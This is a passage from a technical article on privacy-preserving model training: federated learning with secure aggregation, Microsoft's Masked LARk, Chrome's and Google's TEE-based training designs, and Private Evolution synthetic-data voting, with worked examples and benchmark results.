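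The dataset sorts features by where an advertising company could use them under Chrome's privacy proposals. About 80 combine a person's activity on several websites and would be unavailable. About 30 others describe activity on a single site. Chrome's design let a company log only 12 bits of this information per ad display, enough to distinguish 4,096 cases, and replaced the logged value with a wrong one about 1% of the time. This random replacement has an ε of about 12.9, so it offers little formal protection. The 12-bit limit hinders training more than the replacement does.

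User identifiers in the dataset change every day, so researchers can't use it to study a guarantee that covers a person for a week. Criteo sampled displays rather than users, which distorts the number of displays per person, but Sebbar and colleagues provide the true distribution and a way to resample the data to match it. About 36% of displays in the dataset have a click, far more than in practice. To measure accuracy at a realistic click rate of 1%, a researcher has to count each display without a click about 56 times. Sebbar and colleagues report results for ordinary logistic regression but none for private training.

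## Can the computation be moved to where the records are?

An analyst can get more than fixed tables without receiving any records. In the designs below, the analyst sends out a model or a list of questions, a program with access to the records computes the answers, and the analyst gets back a noisy total. Each request can depend on earlier results, as gradient descent requires, but the retired browser interfaces did not allow this.

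| Design | What leaves the device | Who adds the noise | What people have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning, central noise | A clipped gradient | The aggregator | The aggregator |
| Federated learning, secure aggregation | A gradient hidden by random numbers | Each device adds a share | The protocol, and that most devices add their share |
| Two helper servers | Features, with a real and a fake label | The helpers | That the helpers don't work together |
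| Secure hardware | Encrypted records | A program that anyone can read | The hardware and the program |
| Voting | The device's choice among artificial examples | The device, or whoever counts the votes | Whoever adds the noise |

### Gradients computed on phones

Google first tried federated learning on its phone keyboard, Gboard, in 2017 and added formal differential privacy guarantees in 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). In each round, the phones clip their changes to the model, and the server adds noise to the sum before applying it. Clipping limits each phone's total contribution to the round, so the guarantee can protect a whole device instead of a single record.

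A server that adds the noise itself first receives every phone's gradient. *Differential privacy semantics for ODP* describes Google's plan to have separate servers add the noise and update the model on Android. Phones compute gradients or other statistics, a trusted aggregator sums them and adds noise, and an untrusted server uses the noisy totals to update the model. The untrusted server's operator sees only these totals but can still run DP-SGD or DP-FTRL, because it chooses the model that the phones use in each round.

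With secure aggregation, the aggregator doesn't need to see individual gradients. In the protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds it to its value and the other subtracts it, so the numbers cancel in the total. All sums wrap round at a fixed number, such as 100.

| Phone | True value | Random numbers | Value sent |
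|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | +40, +70 | 13 |
| B | 1 | −40, +25 | 86 |
| C | 5 | −70, −25 | 10 |

The values sent add up to 109, which wraps round to the correct total of 9. The server learns nothing else about the three true values. The full protocol also recovers the total when some phones disconnect partway through.

An exact total can still reveal too much, so the phones can add the noise themselves. In *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (2021), each phone converts its gradient to whole numbers and adds a small amount of whole-number noise before the protocol hides the result. The distribution of the phones' combined noise is extremely close to that of the noise a single trusted party would add.

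Suppose 6,500 phones together have to produce noise with a standard deviation of 7C in each entry of the sum, where C is the clipping norm. Each phone then adds noise of only 0.09C, which is far too little to protect its own gradient, so the phones still need secure aggregation. If a tenth of them left out their share, the noise in the sum would fall only from 7C to 6.6C. NIST notes that the finished model is differentially private even if the aggregator is malicious, as long as each participant adds its noise correctly.

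Hiding the gradients also makes it harder to detect when a hacked phone sends an enormous vector, which could ruin the total. PINE, a protocol presented at one of Apple's workshops, lets servers check a vector's Euclidean length without seeing the vector (Apple, 2024). It increases communication by at most a few percent. The draft web standard for ad measurement has no such check.

The phones remain a bottleneck. *PrE-Text* (Hou, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) points out that most phones are too small to train large models, and that training on them takes a lot of computation and communication and is hard for developers to debug.

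### Microsoft's masked gradients

Browsers could compute gradients for ad models in the same way. *Masked LARk* (Pfeiffer, Charles and colleagues, 2021), a proposal from Microsoft, rejects this option because an unknown number of advertising companies would each send models to people's devices and use up the devices' computing power. In the proposal, two helper servers compute the gradients instead.

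After someone sees an ad, the browser records whether a purchase followed. It prepares a report with the ad's features and two possible labels, one real and one fake, in random order. For each label, the report also includes a random-looking number, called a mask, for each helper. The two helpers' masks add up to 1 for the real label and to 0 for the fake one. The advertising company stores these reports but can't read them, because the browser encrypts them for the helpers.

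Each helper computes the gradient for both labels, multiplies each gradient by its mask and adds the results. As an example, the table shows the gradient entry for w0 for record 1 of the toy dataset, whose real label is 1, when all the model's parameters are zero.

| Label | Gradient entry | Mask, helper 1 | Mask, helper 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (real) | −0.5 | 37 | −36 |
| 0 (fake) | 0.5 | 12 | −12 |
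| Masked sum | | −12.5 | 12 |

The company adds −12.5 and 12 to get −0.5, the correct gradient entry, although neither helper knows which label is real. In practice, each helper clips each gradient, adds up a whole batch and adds Laplace noise to the result, and it refuses batches below a minimum size.

This design avoids two obstacles that the draft web standard poses for gradient requests. The company can send the same stored reports to the helpers again after each update, so nobody has to visit the shop a second time. And if no purchase follows an ad, the browser eventually sends a report with 0 as the real label, so the model also learns from people who didn't buy.

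The helpers see the features, so the masks protect only the labels. If two helpers compared their masks, they could read every label. Pfeiffer and colleagues also describe an attack in which the advertising company and one helper recover labels with a specially designed model, but they expect the minimum batch size to limit it. Browsers would send some entirely fake records to create further doubt.

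The stated guarantee covers one response from a helper, so a company that trained for thousands of steps would have to add up the privacy loss from every step. Laplace noise also works poorly for long gradients, and Pfeiffer and colleagues leave Gaussian noise to future work. They tested the system on 500 breast cancer records and 50,000 images of handwritten digits, but not on advertising data. Accuracy stayed competitive over a wide range of noise levels.

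### Chrome's plan for private model training

Google considered using secure hardware for the same purpose. Its proposal, *Private model training*, was to extend Protected Audience, a Chrome interface that ran ad auctions inside the browser using information about a person's visits to other sites. The proposal is in the *TURTLEDOVE* repository of WICG, a community group for early web proposals.

The company that won an auction could log three noisy signals: a 12-bit summary of its choice, how recently the person had joined the relevant interest group, and how often they had joined it. The document gives the signals' combined ε as about 28.4 per auction, but they were hard to train on.

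Under the proposal, the browser would instead encrypt a full list of features, padded to a fixed length so that the length revealed nothing. The company would store these lists with its own data, including the click labels, which it already received without noise. It would then send everything to a secure server, along with a model design, a loss function, starting weights and the amount of privacy budget to spend. The server would train the model with a method such as DP-SGD and return it unencrypted, and the company could use it however it liked.

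Predicting purchases would have required encrypted labels as well, which the document left for later. It also discussed a mode in which a company could compare training settings while seeing only noisy measures of accuracy. The main argument for the design was that adding noise during training does less damage than adding it to every signal beforehand.

The document warned that Chrome might not release the feature soon. WICG archived the repository on 7 November 2025, after Google deprecated Protected Audience and planned to remove it from Chrome. Neither this proposal nor Masked LARk became a standard.

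### Google's system for provably private training

A similar design now trains models for Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which Google Research announced on 2 October 2026. The system relies on AMD's and Intel's trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are protected areas of a server that hide their contents from the server's operator and can prove which software they run.

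1. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in TEEs.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists the key service's software and an access policy. The policy contains the full Python program that may process the data, and fingerprints of the software that will run it.
3. The phone encrypts its training examples, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
4. The key service gives the decryption keys only to TEEs that prove they are running the approved software.
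5. The program trains the model in these TEEs and releases differentially private results.

The phones upload their training data in encrypted form and compute no gradients. Google still calls this federated learning, under a 2024 definition based on people's control over their data rather than on where the computation happens.

In the older system, phone owners could, with a lot of effort, inspect the software on their own devices, but they couldn't check what the server did. Now anyone can read the program in the log and see how it adds noise. In an example policy, the program stops with an error if its privacy loss would exceed a zCDP of 0.58. The operator can also load secret settings, so an auditor has to check that the guarantee holds whatever those settings are.

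The system also has to prevent an operator from getting extra information by restarting a program. If the program ran the same round twice with fresh noise, the operator could average the two results to reduce the noise. Suppose a program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206. It can resume from the state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier state, because it would then release the model from round 200 again.

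### Why stored uploads need less noise

In the older system, the server could use only phones that were charging, on Wi-Fi and free to take part. During 38 days of training a Japanese model, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

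Having all the uploads before training starts also saves privacy budget. Gboard uses a form of DP-FTRL that adds correlated noise, and it needs less of this noise if each phone takes part rarely and at long intervals. The table compares the two systems for an English model after 5,000 rounds, with 6,500 phones per round.

| | Older system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds any phone joined | 8 | 3 |
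| Fewest rounds between a phone's appearances | 561 | 1,822 |
| Noise multiplier for a zCDP of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

The new system had 11.8 million uploads, enough for about 1,800 rounds before it had to reuse any phone's data. The older system had to wait for phones to return and couldn't spread their appearances evenly.

Daly and colleagues then tested the English model on people's phones, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new system's best model had a zCDP of 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use, after adjusting for a difference in the noise method. For an attacker with a 1% false positive rate, the maximum chance of detecting a phone's data falls from about 12% to about 5%. Typing speed and the share of words that people corrected did not change noticeably. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

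The test shows that Google could strengthen the guarantee without making the keyboard worse, but it doesn't show how the system would perform with much larger models. The largest model so far has 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size, and the experiments used as few as 14 machines. Daly and colleagues expect that larger models may need graphics processors inside TEEs and faster communication between machines.

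### What the secure hardware leaves open

The guarantee depends on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current TEEs have known security limitations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips. The chips use such secrets to derive the keys that prove which software they are running, so an attacker who has a root secret may be able to make a fake TEE look genuine. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) raises a related objection to AI features in encrypted messaging.

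The hardware guarantees which program runs, but someone still has to check that the program protects privacy. To demonstrate the interface, the paper includes a short program that adds a random whole number from −10 to 10 to a running sum and releases the result. If a person can change the sum by 1, an observer who knows the rest of the data has a 1 in 21 chance of being able to prove from a release that the person took part. Google's system would run this program if a policy in the log allowed it.

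The operator can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. This rules out privacy amplification by sampling. Daly and colleagues suggest verifiably shuffling the uploads, or having the program request more than it uses.

Encryption keys expire after a set time, such as 30 days, so that nobody can decrypt old uploads, but the key service enforces this only on a best-effort basis. Because of the limit, waiting longer for more phones leaves less time for training.

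Other systems use TEEs differently. In Meta's Papaya, phones compute the gradients and TEEs only add them up. An earlier Google system, described in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025), runs a language model inside TEEs to summarise people's data and then releases differentially private statistics. Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, combine TEEs with a new cryptographic protocol for secure aggregation.

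### Votes instead of gradients

An analyst can also learn from private records without computing gradients. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Private Evolution, which uses a public model that can generate examples, such as images or text, and never changes that model's parameters.

1. The analyst asks the model for a set of random candidates, without using any private data.
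2. Each private record votes for the candidate closest to it. To measure distance, a second public model turns every example into an embedding (a list of numbers).
3. The data holder counts the votes for each candidate and adds Gaussian noise to every count.
4. The analyst applies a threshold to remove candidates whose count is mostly noise, then draws from the rest at random, favouring those with more votes.
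5. The model generates variations of the chosen candidates, which become the candidates for the next round.

Suppose 1,000 people each vote with one email.

| Candidate email | Votes | Noisy votes |
|---|---|---|
| A tennis match tomorrow | 420 | 409 |
| A dentist's appointment | 310 | 325 |
| An overdue invoice | 265 | 259 |
| A poem about a lighthouse | 5 | 18 |

A threshold of 30 would remove the poem. The next round might include emails about football, a doctor's appointment and a late delivery. In effect, the votes form a contingency table with new categories in every round.

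Adding or removing a record changes one count by 1, so the L2 sensitivity is 1. Over T rounds with noise of standard deviation σ, the total privacy loss equals that of a single release with noise σ/√T. For ten rounds at ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−5), σ is about 12 votes, however many parameters the public model has. But the votes have to outweigh this noise. With 100,000 records, the average candidate gets 100 votes if there are 1,000 candidates, but only one if there are 100,000.

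The company that runs the public model sees only the candidates, which depend on the private data only through noisy votes. The guarantee therefore also holds against that company. It doesn't cover the data used to train the public model.

*Is API Access to LLMs Useful for Generating Private Synthetic Tabular Data?* (2025) describes a version of the method for tables that gives a language model the column names and data types and asks for candidate rows. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that single votes are limited because replacing one record with another either changes nothing or moves a whole vote, regardless of how similar the two records are.

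Lin and colleagues proved that the candidates converge to the private data under certain assumptions. According to *Private Evolution Converges* (2025), this proof applies to a different version of the algorithm from the one people use in practice.

### Apple's use of voting

In 2025, Apple described a similar method for improving features that work with longer text, such as email summaries. Apple's polling about emoji prompts works for short fragments but not for whole emails.

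Apple has a language model write many artificial emails on a variety of topics, such as "Would you like to play tennis tomorrow at 11:30AM?" It sends their embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a sample of its recent emails, which never leave the device, and picks the closest artificial email. It then sends back a noisy signal indicating which one it picked, so Apple can learn which artificial emails are popular overall but not which one a particular device chose.

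Apple can use the most popular artificial emails directly to train or test its models. It can also create variations, for example by replacing tennis with soccer, and run another round. At the time of the announcement, Apple used this method only in beta releases and planned to extend it to email summaries for people who had opted in. The announcement doesn't include a value of ε or any measurement of how much the features improved.

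### Where voting beats DP-SGD, and where it fails

Voting works well when the public model can already produce examples like the private ones. Lin and colleagues used a model trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photos, to imitate the small photos in CIFAR-10. They measured quality by FID, which is lower when generated images match real ones more closely. Voting reached an FID below 7.9 at ε = 0.67, while the best earlier method, which fine-tuned a model with DP-SGD, needed ε = 32.

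DP-SGD still did better when the goal was a single classifier. Five classifiers trained on the artificial photos reached a combined accuracy of 84.8%. A classifier pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the private photos with differential privacy reached 94.8% at ε = 1.

Voting also did worse on private images that looked nothing like the public ones. On microscope images of lymph nodes, a classifier trained on the voted images detected cancer with 80.3% accuracy at ε = 10, while one based on DP fine-tuning reached 91.1%. Random guessing gives 50%. Lin and colleagues conclude that training is the better option when no similar public model exists and the holder has enough private data.

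Hou and colleagues found that, for text held on many devices, small models trained on text chosen by voting beat small models trained on the devices themselves, at ε = 1.29 and ε = 7.58. Voting also let the researchers fine-tune large models that wouldn't fit on a phone.

These results don't show whether voting can teach a model new facts. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with articles about invented creatures and with news published after the models' training. Each answer appeared in about 200 creature articles or at least 200 news articles, so a private method could in principle learn it without depending on any one article. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each model trained on artificial text from a generator of the same size.

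| Training text | Creatures, 1B | News, 1B | Creatures, 4B | News, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 9.6 | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Voting, ε = 10 | 0.2 | 9.2 | | |
| DP-SGD generator, ε = 10 | | | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| DP-SGD generator, ε = 100 | 6.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Generator without privacy | 86.3 | 53.0 | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Real articles | 88.2 | 51.3 | 96.4 | 70.4 |

The models trained on voted text did slightly worse than models with no extra training. Votes can only choose among the candidates that the public model produces. If a creature's name was not in that model's training data, the model is very unlikely to generate an article with the right facts about it, so the votes go to articles that only have the right style. *MAPLE* (2026) tries to improve the first set of candidates with privately released information about the documents.

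DP-SGD transferred some facts at ε = 100, but far fewer than training without privacy did. At ε = 10, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on the news questions than it did with no extra training. Liu and colleagues suggest that clipping is partly responsible, because unfamiliar names and numbers tend to produce long gradients. Training directly on the real articles with DP-SGD was only slightly better, so generating artificial text was not the main problem. Text from the DP-SGD generator began to help on the news questions only for facts that appeared in about 600 articles or more.
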